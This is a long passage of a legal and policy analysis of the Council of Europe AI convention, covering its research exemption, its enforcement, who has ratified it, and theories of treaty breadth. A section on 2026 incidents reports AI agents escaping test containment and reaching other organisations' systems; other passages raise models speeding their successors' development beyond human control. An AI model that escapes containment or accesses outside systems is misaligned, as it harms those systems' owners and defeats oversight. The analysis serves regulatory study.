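Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless "testing or similar activities" are carried out in a way that has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

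Article 3(1) limits the convention to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so the convention would not cover harmless research even without the research exemption. The exemption therefore matters only for research that could affect people's rights but does not involve testing or anything similar. For example, a developer that copies millions of personal photographs to train a model could interfere with privacy, but collecting data is not a test, so the convention probably does not apply until the model is made available.

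That may change on release. According to the explanatory report, systems that developers make available must "in principle" comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development". A state could then have to deal with the use of the photographs, but it may never have to if the developer doesn't release the model.

Hoxtell describes the dispute over research as minor compared with those over companies and national security. Civil society groups wanted duties at every stage, because developers could otherwise build harmful systems without scrutiny. Some wanted compulsory assessments at the design stage. Most government officials feared that detailed rules would discourage innovation, and argued that the treaty should concentrate on deployment, when harm to people's rights occurs. That argument is reasonable for a system that screens welfare claims, which can harm nobody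 until an agency uses it, but it is weaker for an AI agent, which can take actions on a computer by itself and so can do damage during a test.

The December 2023 draft contained several options for how to treat research. Option A exempted research unless someone tested a system "or otherwise used" it in a way that could interfere with the values the convention protects. One proposal under Option B would have covered research whenever it was part of designing or developing an AI system. Option C merely protected research that complied with national law.

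The final text makes two changes to Option A. It limits the exemption to systems "not yet made available for use", which narrows it because research on a system already in use no longer qualifies. It also replaces "otherwise used" with "similar activities", which may widen the exemption. Under Option A, harmful use of an unreleased model inside a company would have ended the exemption. Under the final text, a lawyer would have to show that the use resembled testing, or that the company had already made the model available.

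### When a model becomes available for use

Whether staff access makes a model "available for use" matters especially for frontier AI developers. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before its public release. Companies may also keep a model in-house permanently. Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, is particularly concerned about companies using their best models to build more capable ones. Some researchers fear that this could speed up progress so much that people would no longer understand or control the results.

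The convention does not define "available for use". The explanatory report lists "supply/making the systems available for use" as a stage between testing and deployment, and "supply" suggests that a model becomes available only when outsiders can use it. But the phrase could also cover models used only inside the company that developed them. Employees who use a model every day have access to it, and Pistillo defines internal deployment as making a model or system "available for use within the provider itself". The drafters also meant the convention to cover all activities from a system's design to its retirement, which supports the wider reading.

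The exemption is also limited to research and development. A company that uses an unreleased model to sort job applications is doing neither, so the convention applies on both readings. The hard case is a model that helps engineers train its successor. Even if giving staff access counts as making the first model available, the successor is not yet available, and a developer could argue that all work on it is exempt research.

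### One model from training to release

Suppose the convention is in force and a developer's home state has joined it. The developer trains a general-purpose model, lets its staff use it for six months, tests it as an agent, and then releases it. The state's duties depend on the stage the model has reached, and on whether the state has promised to apply Chapters II to VI to companies or to take "other appropriate measures" instead.

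| Stage | Does the convention apply? | State that applies the full chapters | State that takes other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Generally no | No duty to regulate the training | The same |
| Internal use for research | Disputed | If it applies: risk management, including testing before staff get access where appropriate | If it applies: some suitable response, such as a voluntary code |
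| Internal use for hiring | Yes | Risk management, information for applicants and a way to complain | Could rely on existing discrimination law |
| Agent tests in a sealed environment | Probably no | No duty to regulate the tests | The same |
| Agent tests that could reach real systems | Yes, if they could interfere with the protected values | Risk management, monitoring, documentation and remedies | Could rely on hacking laws and a voluntary code |
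| Release | Yes | All the relevant duties, and in principle a look back at design and development | A suitable response to the risks |

During training, the state still has two weak duties, because Article 3(3) expressly preserves Articles 13 and 25(2). Article 13 calls on it to enable supervised test environments where appropriate. Article 25(2) requires parties to exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about significant risks, including those that arise "in research contexts" and in the private sector. If the government learned that the half-trained model could help someone attack hospitals, it would have to consider warning the other parties. This duty applies whichever option the state has chosen for companies, but it does not require the developer to tell the government.

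Under Article 16, states must require testing, where appropriate, before developers make systems "available for first use". This covers the months of internal use only if staff access counts as first use. If it does, a state that applies the full chapters should consider requiring tests before employees start work with the model. If only outside access counts, the developer could use the model for research for six months and test it just before release.

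In an agent test, the developer might ask the model to break into a mock company network. The test is probably exempt if the network is sealed and contains no real people's data, but it may be covered if a mistake in the setup leaves a route to the internet. The state cannot know which tests the convention covers unless it asks developers how they contain their agents, including in tests that turn out to be exempt. A state that applies the full chapters would therefore need to look at containment before anything went wrong, although the convention does not explicitly require this.

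Release settles whether the convention applies, but the state keeps the wide choice of measures that Article 16 and the clause on companies allow.

### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, several leading developers disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond the limits of tests and reached other organisations' systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. These incidents are close to what the exception in Article 3(3) describes, which is testing before release that affects the outside world.

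A government could argue that if an agent escapes a test and reaches real systems, the test had the potential to interfere with people's rights, since such systems often hold personal data. The developer might answer that the exception concerns how it conducted the test, and that it had tried to keep the agent contained. The government's argument is better, because "potential" does not depend on what the developer intended. If it did, a developer could keep the exemption by misjudging its own security.

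It is harder to show which protected value was at risk. An agent that copies a company's software might cause serious losses without clearly affecting human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore not apply to an incident that most security experts would consider grave. A rule for frontier AI developers could avoid this problem by covering any unauthorised access to outside systems.

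Even if the convention applied, it would not require the developer to report the escape to a regulator by a deadline, whichever option its home state had chosen for companies.

### The same argument under the EU AI Act

The incidents have started a similar dispute in the EU. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts a system into service. As adopted in 2024, this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate exemption covers models and systems built and used solely for scientific research.

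According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the EU's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews first reported the investigation in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and asked whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

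Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both comments from the Euronews report, along with the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

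The Commission took a broader position when it told Tech Policy Press, which published Soares's article, that developers of advanced models must manage serious risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. Soares also reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a test incident in May. This implies the Commission thinks at least some duties already apply during testing.

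The dispute tends to mix two issues that Pistillo's analysis, written before the incidents, helps to separate. If the Act covers a model, its developer may have to manage risks before release as well as after. A separate question is whether the Act covers a model that the developer never releases. Pistillo argues that internal deployment can bring a model within the Act unless the developer built and uses it only for scientific research, but accepts that the question remains open. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that unreleased models may be covered. This matters in practice because, according to OpenAI's technical report on one incident, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

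*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

The convention's exception handles the case of an escaped agent better than the AI Act's exemption does, because it depends mainly on whether the test could have interfered with people's rights, while under the Act lawyers also have to argue about when a product enters the market. But once the Act applies, it gives regulators far more power, including the power to restrict or recall a model.

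This difference could cause trouble for the EU, which has promised to apply the convention's full chapters to companies mainly through the AI Act. If a court accepted Scannell's reading, the convention would cover some dangerous tests that the Act does not. The EU would then have to amend the Act or rely on other laws, such as hacking or data protection laws.

As Pistillo notes, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their models, so the duty applies whether or not a developer has released a model or put it on the market.

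## What the treaty can enforce, and who has joined it

If a government ignored an escaped AI agent, or anything else the convention covers, other governments could ask it to explain itself, but the treaty would not let them fine it or force it into court. They cannot do even that yet, because the meeting where they would ask will exist only once the convention takes effect. In October 2026 the convention still needed four more ratifications to enter into force.

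### The Conference of the Parties

Article 23 of the final text requires the parties to consult "periodically" but sets no interval. Under the same article, the Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the Conference of the Parties when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

The Conference can discuss problems with the treaty, including the effects of states' declarations about companies, and recommend how to interpret an article. It could, for example, recommend that parties treat a model as "available for use" once a developer's staff start working with it, which would answer the main open question about internal deployment. But the treaty does not make such recommendations binding, so a developer's home state could keep reading the phrase more narrowly.

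Even so, Stoyanova expects the Conference's work to help lawyers interpret the convention. A PACE committee also hoped the Conference would adopt "a dynamic interpretation" of the text.

How much the Conference does will depend on rules that nobody has written yet. The parties must adopt them by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so any early party could block a rule it disliked. The rules will settle the format of national reports, and probably how the Conference votes and whether campaigners can attend. Hoxtell expects the first few parties to set the standard for how much governments disclose. Detailed early reports would make it awkward for later parties to submit vague ones, but they might discourage other governments from joining.

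Parties from outside the Council of Europe must help pay for the Conference, and each would agree its share with the Committee of Ministers. This gives the Council of Europe a financial reason to want the United States, Canada and Japan as parties. According to Hoxtell, the Council's budget is tight, partly because it expelled Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and this raises doubts about whether it can manage the convention in the long term.

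### Reports and national oversight

Each party must report within two years of joining and "periodically" after that. Each report must describe what the government has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address the risks from companies. The treaty does not appoint anyone to check whether reports are accurate, but the Conference could set up a review because it decides "the format and the process" for reporting.

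Bodies inside each country would therefore do most of the checking. The June 2022 draft required states to have independent and impartial supervisory authorities. Article 26 of the final text requires only "one or more effective mechanisms", but these must also work independently and impartially, and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. The negotiations weakened oversight much less than they weakened the bans or the right to human review.

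"Mechanisms" is a looser word than "authorities", so a government could assign oversight to its data protection regulator or ombudsman, or divide it among several institutions. That may be sensible in a country like San Marino, which has little need for a separate AI regulator. Hoxtell expects some small states to lack the resources for effective oversight and some large ones to do the minimum.

Article 26 lies outside Chapters II to VI, so it applies whatever a state has declared about companies. A government that chooses "other appropriate measures" still needs an independent body to check that it is addressing the risks companies create. However, the body oversees the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so it would start from the measures the government had chosen. If the only measure were a voluntary code, the body could report that developers were ignoring it. But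 it might not have the power to demand a developer's test results, because the obligations it oversees are the state's.

### What happens if a party does nothing

Suppose a state joins on 1 April 2027 and then takes no action at all.

1. It appoints no oversight body, so nobody at home has the specific task of pointing out the breach. People harmed by AI can use only the courts and regulators that already exist.
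2. On 1 April 2029 its first report becomes overdue. Other parties can raise this at the Conference.
3. The Conference can discuss the matter and recommend that the state act.
4. Another party can open a dispute. Under Article 29 the two governments must seek a settlement by negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice", which could include the Conference. Neither can insist on a court or an arbitrator.
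5. If the state still refuses, the convention provides no further step.

The Conference can restrict a party's participation if the state has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's principles. It can also restrict a state that was never a member if the Committee of Ministers has broken off relations with it on similar grounds. These are the only two cases, so failing to comply with the AI convention would not be enough by itself.

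Other parties would easily see if a government had done nothing. They would find it harder to challenge one that reported on time and declared its existing laws sufficient, because no international body could rule on whether those laws were enough.

A party can also leave after waiting just over three months. A state under pressure over how it treats companies would not need to leave, because it could amend its declaration instead.

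The convention is therefore near the bottom of Abbott and colleagues' scale of delegation. Independent national oversight makes up for some of this, though how much will vary by country.

### Federal states and amendments

The treaty permits one reservation, for federal states. A government that makes it accepts the convention's duties only as far as they fit the division of powers between the central government and its constituent states. The convention must still apply to the central government. On matters that belong to the constituent states, the central government must tell them about the relevant provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

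If the United States ratified with this reservation, its federal agencies would have to follow the convention. But if police in Texas scanned a crowd with facial recognition, the federal government might only have to recommend the treaty to the state's authorities. The reservation would be a weaker excuse for not regulating frontier AI developers, because Congress has wide power to regulate companies that trade across state lines. Canada and Switzerland, which are also federal, could make the same reservation when they ratify. None of the three countries made it when they signed.

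Tightening the treaty later would be slow. Any party, the Conference or the Committee of Ministers can propose an amendment. The Conference gives an opinion on it, and the Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve it. It then takes effect only if every party accepts it. The Committee consists of all 46 Council of Europe members, whether or not they have joined the convention, so governments that had never ratified it could help block an amendment that all the parties wanted. A party outside the Council of Europe, such as Japan, would have no vote until the last stage, when it could veto the amendment.

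### What courts could do with the text

The European Court of Human Rights cannot rule that a state has broken the AI convention, because its task is to apply the European Convention on Human Rights. But it can use other treaties to help interpret that Convention. Stoyanova describes this as the Court's standard practice, including with other Council of Europe treaties, and argues that the AI convention's principles could guide the development of human rights standards for AI.

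Suppose an agency stops a woman's housing benefit because an algorithm flagged her as a likely fraudster, and refuses to explain why. She could not ask the Strasbourg court to enforce Article 14 of the AI convention, which requires that people get enough information to contest such a decision. But she could argue that the agency had violated her right to a fair hearing or to private life, and cite Article 14 as evidence of what European governments now consider adequate. The court's jurisdiction covers all 46 member states, so she might try this even in a country that had not ratified the AI convention, though its government could object to being judged by a treaty it had never accepted.

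Hoxtell notes that the Court could also consult the explanatory report. This would give some effect to the detail that negotiators moved out of the articles and into the report.

The articles are so general that they are of limited use to judges. Article 4, for instance, requires AI activities to be consistent with states' existing human rights obligations. A judge would still have to look to human rights law to find out what those obligations require of an AI developer, and Stoyanova says that law has yet to produce precise standards in this area. The articles on information, complaints, testing and documentation would help more, and the right to human review in the June 2022 draft would have helped more still.

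National judges could use the text in similar ways. One of Hoxtell's interviewees suggested that a judge applying domestic law could rely on the convention to stop AI systems from replacing human decisions in ways that undermine fundamental rights. That seems optimistic, because the negotiators removed human review from the articles. A judge would have to derive a requirement for it from the duty to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" or from the general promise of effective safeguards.

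Whether courts can enforce the convention also depends on a country's constitution. British courts cannot enforce a treaty until Parliament passes a law implementing it. Courts in some other countries can apply ratified treaties directly, but usually only where the wording is exact enough to decide a case, and few of the convention's articles are that exact. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), states should provide the convention's remedies through their existing legal frameworks, so most claimants would have to start from national law.

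### Who has signed and who has ratified

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's copy of the Council of Europe's treaty record listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Ten signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and eleven more followed over the next 21 months, most recently Albania. The Council of Europe (2026) also counted 21 signatories when it announced Albania's signature on 15 June.

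| Group | Signed | Not signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, for its 27 members | Yes | | 15 May 2026 |
| The 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Türkiye | None |
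| The 11 observer states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru | None |

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts as one of the five, although it covers 27 countries, and does not count towards the three. EU governments have left the treaty to the Union, so in practice the three will have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Ukraine could therefore bring the treaty into force together with the EU, but the United States, Canada and Japan could not, because none of them is a Council of Europe member.

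Nothing suggests that the position had changed by early December. On 2 December the front page of the Council of Europe's treaty website featured recent signatures of conventions on sport and television co-production, but none of the AI convention. This is weak evidence, since the page is not a complete list. The treaty could not have been in force by then, because even if four more states had ratified it on 24 October, the three-month wait would have delayed its start until 1 February 2027. A fifth ratification in late December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

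According to the treaty record, the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified the treaty, and France has not signed separately from the EU. Some websites nevertheless describe the treaty as in force or give a date when it supposedly took effect. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) lists all three among the countries that had ratified it and gives 1 November 2025 as the starting date.

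A slow start does not prove that a treaty has failed. The Council of Europe's first data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and did not take effect until 1985. By December 2026, the AI convention had been open for 27 months. But AI is changing faster than data protection did, and a government that waits four years may find that its position on AI has changed completely.

### Why the EU ratified first

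The EU signed the convention in 2024, and the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2025 that the EU conclude it. The European Parliament gave its consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Although the article's title refers to signature, the vote cleared the way for ratification, which followed on 15 May 2026.

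The large majority is less surprising given how little the EU had to change. European Interest explains that the AI Act and related laws already set a higher standard of protection. EU members also continue to apply EU rules among themselves under Article 27 of the convention, so the AI Act would normally govern a dispute between France and Germany about an AI system. The convention matters mainly for the EU's relations with other parties, and there are no other parties yet.

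The EU's ratification is poor evidence that the treaty can change what governments do, because the text already matches EU law. A government without anything like the AI Act would provide a better test, since it would have to decide what to add to its laws when it ratified.

### The United States since 2025

The United States signed the treaty under President Biden on 5 September 2024. The Trump administration has not ratified it, and the treaty record of October 2026 shows no renunciation of the signature. Leaving a signature in place requires nothing of an administration, so it is little evidence of support for the treaty. The administration's decision to rescind Biden's order on AI is a clearer sign of its attitude.

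Hoxtell wrote in November 2025 that American ratification under Trump was "highly unlikely". That judgment rests on one interview with a government negotiator, but nothing in the following year contradicted it. Hoxtell also found that political interest had moved from binding international rules to economic competition and national security, which would make ratification harder for other governments too. Even a president who favoured the convention would normally need the support of two thirds of the senators voting.

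The final text would require fairly little of the United States because it lets each party choose how to address private companies, exempts national security activities and includes a federal clause. The negotiators removed most of the legal obstacles to American membership, but they could not ensure that the next administration would want to join.

### What the concessions gained

The five governments that had reportedly threatened to stay out over the treatment of companies all signed the treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan in February 2025. The five would probably not have signed a treaty that applied its full duties to every company, so the concessions seem to have secured their signatures. None of the five had ratified the treaty by October 2026.

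Hoxtell says the flexible text attracted more signatories, chiefly the United States, but made the treaty less effective. The weaker wording applies to every party, including those that would have accepted stricter terms, and it remains in place even if the United States never joins. Signing commits the United States to very little. Under general international law, a state that has signed a treaty should not act to defeat its purpose, but it can end even that duty by announcing that it does not intend to ratify.

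People in the EU lose little from this exchange because they have the AI Act, and Norwegians lose less than most because their government has promised to apply the full chapters to companies. The people most likely to lose out live in countries such as Moldova or Georgia, whose governments might have ratified a stricter text and then had to pass laws to match it.

Defenders of the compromise can reply that a treaty has value before anyone ratifies it. Governments without experience of regulating AI can use its principles as a starting point, and Hoxtell thinks its flexibility makes this easier because they don't have to copy another country's system. In June 2025 the Council of Europe trained 100 people from 30 countries in HUDERIA, its voluntary method for assessing risks. Chile, Ecuador, Brazil, Ghana, South Korea and Cameroon have shown interest in becoming observers of the Council's work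 on AI.

These benefits are real, but most do not depend on the concessions. Governments that have not signed the convention can still use HUDERIA, and a country looking for a model law could learn at least as much from a stricter treaty. The concessions matter here mainly if American, British and Japanese signatures make other governments take the text more seriously. That is plausible, and Uruguay signed after all three, but governments also draw on the AI Act and the OECD's principles, so the convention's influence would be hard to isolate.

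Only parties are entitled to a seat in the Conference, so the prospect of a seat is a reason to expect more ratifications, not a benefit of signing alone. Hoxtell suggests that if some important states ratify, others may follow so that they can help design the Conference and influence its decisions. This incentive is stronger because the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. A state that joins in the first year can block procedures it dislikes, while one that joins later has to accept those already adopted. If the treaty took effect on 1 April 2027, a government would have to ratify before the end of that year to be a party by the deadline for adopting the rules.

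But the seat is worth having only if the Conference does something governments care about, and its powers are limited to discussing and recommending. A US administration that opposed international rules on AI might decide it could safely stay out. It would then have no veto over amendments, so the parties could strengthen the clause on companies without American consent, provided that the Committee of Ministers approved and every party agreed, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan if they had joined by then.

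## Did wide participation cause the loss of detail?

Critics often blame the convention's general wording on the effort to bring in governments from outside Europe. Stoyanova, for example, cites a civil society statement for the view that the involvement of states such as the United States diluted the treaty's safeguards. The argument has three steps:

1. Important outsiders would join only if the text was weaker.
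2. The other negotiators wanted them to join.
3. The negotiators therefore weakened the text.

Wide participation might explain the loss of detail in some clauses but not others. Even where the outsiders demanded a weaker clause, European governments might have removed the same detail for their own reasons.

### What the outsiders refused to sign

There is good evidence of a refusal over the clause on companies. Akin Gump reported that five governments had threatened to stay out, and an official who took part in the talks confirmed the American position to Hoxtell.

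None of the published accounts describes a similar threat over the bans, human review, liability or safety requirements. Japan called several of these duties too ambitious in 2022 and asked for changes, but it did not say that it would otherwise stay out. In June 2023 Euractiv reported that "certain governments" wanted to turn rights such as data protection and non-discrimination into general principles, and that some wanted discretion to restrict access to remedies. Euractiv did not name these governments, so they may have been European.

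On national security the argument fails, because the United States wanted the treaty to cover more than the EU did.

Calling the five "outsiders" is also slightly wrong, because one of them, the United Kingdom, is a member of the Council of Europe. A treaty negotiated without observer states would still have faced British opposition to covering companies.

Even for the duties covering companies, the five governments needed a weaker version only for themselves. Under the European Commission's opt-out, the United States could have exempted its own companies while the full duties applied by default elsewhere. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators insisted that the United States could sign only with the opt-in. Their position reflected domestic politics and the limits of the executive's authority over private companies. An American exemption under the opt-out would also have stayed within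 those legal limits, so they do not by themselves explain why the default had to change for everyone.

### Who wanted wide membership

The evidence that the other negotiators wanted the outsiders to join is much stronger. Agence Europe reported that the committee was already aiming for the "broadest possible acceptance" while it was drafting. Lamont traces the long dispute over companies to the need to keep Canada, Japan and the United States on board. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, later wrote that rules on AI had to be binding but flexible enough for potential signatories to adapt them to their own legal systems.

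European governments shared this aim. Hoxtell concludes that the EU's main goal was to make the treaty as relevant as possible internationally, even if that made it less strict. A Commission representative told Hoxtell that European negotiators accepted a more flexible text in exchange for a more global treaty. This is unusually direct evidence, since the Commission had little to gain from admitting it.

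The evidence about individual governments is thinner. Hoxtell lists eight EU members, including Germany, France and Spain, that put broad participation first. The same eight appear in an article Hoxtell cites, National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* (2024), by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, so the two lists are not independent evidence. Neither source gives the views of the other 19 EU governments.

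American pressure worked only because the Europeans wanted wide participation, though some accounts treat the two as competing explanations. The EU's members had enough votes to pass a stricter treaty with fewer parties. If they had been content with that, an American refusal to sign would not have deprived them of anything they wanted.

### The theory of depth and breadth

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal proposed a "law of the least ambitious program". It holds that if every significant party must agree, and each judges a proposal only on its merits, governments can adopt only measures that the least enthusiastic party will accept. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) lists the law's assumptions: decisions are unanimous, governments act rationally, and each cares only about its own gains.

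Suppose five countries are negotiating how many safety tests a company must run before it releases an AI model. Country A would accept up to ten tests, B and C eight, D six, and E only two. A, B, C and D each have one AI company, and E has sixteen.

| Agreement | Tests each company must run | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| All five countries, same duty | 2 | 20 companies × 2 = 40 |
| A, B, C and D only | 6 | 4 companies × 6 = 24 |
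| All five, with a lower duty for E | 6 in A to D, 2 in E | 24 + 32 = 56 |

Including E cuts the duty in the other four countries from six tests to two, but it still produces more testing overall because most of the companies are in E. If E had only one company, the treaty with all five would produce ten tests, and the other four countries would do better without E. Whether a country's membership is worth a loss of detail, and how much, depends on how many companies it would bring under the treaty.

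Underdal later added that only "pivotal" parties, those the agreement needs, have a veto in practice. Hovi and Sprinz point out that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect without the United States. The AI convention can also take effect without the United States, which was pivotal only because the Europeans wanted a treaty with global reach.

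George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom developed a related argument in 1998. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates it with eleven countries, ranked from most to least cooperative, that vote on a single shared policy. If all eleven join and a simple majority decides, they adopt the policy the sixth country prefers, because that country is in the middle. If only the five most cooperative countries join, they adopt the policy the third prefers, which is much stricter. Downs and colleagues concluded that agreements that start with few members tend to end up deeper than those that start with many.

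Gilligan objects that this trade-off arises only if every member must adopt the same policy. Suppose two countries want to clean up a shared lake and a third is reluctant. The third wants permission to pollute more itself but does not want the others to, so the first two gain nothing by relaxing their own limits. All three can be better off if the keen countries accept strict limits and the reluctant one accepts a loose limit.

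Gilligan tests this with a bargaining model. Without a treaty, four countries would each emit one unit of pollution and a fifth would emit two, for a total of six.

| | Four countries join | All five join |
|---|---|---|
| Country that proposes the treaty | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three keen countries | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant country | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 3.5 | 2.2 |

When the reluctant country joins, three of the others accept deeper cuts in return, because they gain so much from its cuts.

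The model leaves out some difficulties that matter for AI. In it, each country's preferred level of pollution does not depend on what the others do, but a government may refuse to impose costly tests on its AI companies if foreign competitors escape them. Gilligan also assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited country accepts, but the reluctant country in the example would be better off staying out if the other four went ahead. The United States was in that position because it could stay out of the convention and still benefit if other governments made AI safer.

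### How the theory fits the convention

The convention's clause on companies follows Gilligan's approach, because each state chooses what it will do. If the United States chooses "other appropriate measures", Norway's promise to apply the full chapters to its companies remains just as strict. The opt-out would also have let each state choose, but with a stricter default.

The contents of those chapters are a different matter, because the same articles apply to every party. When negotiators removed human review and made safety requirements optional, they reduced what Norway promised as well as what the United States might promise. They could have avoided this by putting the bans and the right to human review in an optional protocol, a separate treaty for states that wanted to go further. Wide membership therefore did not force them to remove these duties for everyone.

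Hovi and Sprinz describe another effect that may have encouraged caution. If changing a rule requires unanimity, the most reluctant government can block the rule before it is adopted, and the keenest can block any attempt to relax it afterwards. The AI convention requires unanimity for amendments, so a government that had agreed to ban biometric identification in 2024 could not have relaxed the ban later without the other parties' consent, although it could have left the treaty. General wording avoided this risk at a time when few governments were sure what AI rules they would want in five years.

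The least ambitious government does not always get its way. Hovi and Sprinz cite EU talks in the 1980s on pollution from large power stations. Every government had a veto, and the United Kingdom was the most reluctant. The others compensated its former allies until it was isolated, and it then made concessions. No published account of the AI talks suggests that anyone split Canada, Japan or the United Kingdom from the United States before the compromise of March 2024.

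### European reasons for a weaker text

According to Stoyanova, the preparatory committee's feasibility study of December 2020 gave three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to accept a general text, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The second reason is an argument for wide membership, and the same committee recommended wording that would make it easier for non-European states to join. The wish for wide membership therefore influenced the treaty's form more than two years before the United States proposed its opt-in.

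But the choice of a framework convention cannot explain why specific duties disappeared later. A framework convention can contain a few exact duties. The Council of Europe had already chosen that form when Schneider wrote the June 2022 draft, which included bans and a right to human review.

Because of the EU's AI Act, EU governments had little to lose from a weak treaty. In its proposal to ratify, the European Commission listed the convention's main subjects, including transparency, data protection and accountability, and said that the Act already covered them. This helps explain why the EU conceded so easily, but not why anyone wanted weaker wording.

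The Act was also unfinished for most of the talks, so the Commission had reason to avoid any treaty duty that EU legislators might later reject. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the Commission was reluctant to go beyond the Act unless doing so strengthened human rights, although it supported whistleblower protection. Euractiv reported in June 2023 that the treaty's timetable had slipped until it matched the Act's.

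The unfinished Act could therefore have limited how strict the convention became, but caution about the Act can't have been the main reason the convention lacks specific duties. If it had been, the final text should have come close to the Act once EU legislators reached a deal in December 2023. The Act bans social scoring and requires human oversight, accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems. The convention contains no such bans and makes requirements on quality and security optional. According to National Law Review, the Commission had wanted the treaty to provide for bans on uses such as social scoring.

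Governments also protected their own activities. EU states insisted on excluding national security, and officials from most governments resisted detailed rules on research. National Law Review reports that the Commission also wanted to exempt law enforcement and to let states limit transparency when police were preventing or investigating crimes. The final text does not exempt law enforcement. If the EU had got everything it wanted on policing, the treaty would have been weaker than the one the observer states accepted.

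### Three broad treaties with exact duties

Many countries have joined treaties that contain specific duties. Three of these treaties resemble the AI convention. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime also came from the Council of Europe, the Montreal Protocol followed a general framework convention, and the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control deals with a powerful industry.

| Treaty | Exact duties | Main holdouts | Ratification |
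|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention (2001) | Make nine kinds of conduct criminal, such as hacking and computer fraud; be able to order the preservation of data for up to 90 days; run a contact point that answers at any hour | Russia, China and India | In force July 2004; United States ratified in 2006; about 80 parties by 2025 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Freeze consumption of five ozone-destroying gases at 1986 levels; cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998 | China until 1991, India until 1992 | In force January 1989; all members of the United Nations have joined |
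| Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (2003) | Put health warnings on at least 30% of the main surfaces of packets within three years; ban tobacco advertising within five, as far as the constitution allows | United States, Indonesia, Argentina and Switzerland | In force February 2005; more than 180 parties, but the United States has only signed |

#### The Budapest Convention

The United States, Canada and Japan helped negotiate both the Budapest Convention and the AI convention as observers, and all three later ratified the Budapest Convention. Their presence alone in a Council of Europe negotiation therefore does not prevent exact duties.

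Agreement was easier on cybercrime because each government benefits directly when the others accept the same definitions and deadlines. If a hacker in Romania steals from a bank in Ohio, American police need Romanian law to treat the theft as a crime, and they need someone in Romania to preserve the evidence before it disappears. A government gains much less when another country promises to let its citizens challenge an algorithm.

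The United States also already had federal laws against hacking, so it could ratify without passing new ones. A duty to regulate private AI developers would have required new federal laws.

When governments could not agree, the negotiators allowed exceptions and kept most of the text exact. States could make reservations on specified points, and another clause covered federal states. Some governments also wanted to outlaw racist material online, which American free speech law would not have allowed. The Council of Europe put this duty in a separate protocol in 2003, which the United States has not signed. Governments that wanted the duty could accept it without changing what the United States had to do.

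A duty can be exact without naming a technology. Hoxtell reports a Council of Europe official's view that the Budapest Convention has lasted because it does not depend on particular technologies, and defenders of general wording make the same argument for the AI convention. But the Budapest Convention's phrase "access without right" to a computer system is exact, and it describes hacking in 2026 as well as in 2001. A right to human review would likewise apply to any kind of AI model.

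Exact duties did not make the Budapest Convention slower to take effect either. Five smaller European states had ratified it within 28 months of its opening for signature. The AI convention had been open for 27 months by December 2026 and had one ratification. The comparison is imperfect, because EU members could ratify the Budapest Convention individually, while the Union ratifies the AI convention for all of them.

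#### The Montreal Protocol

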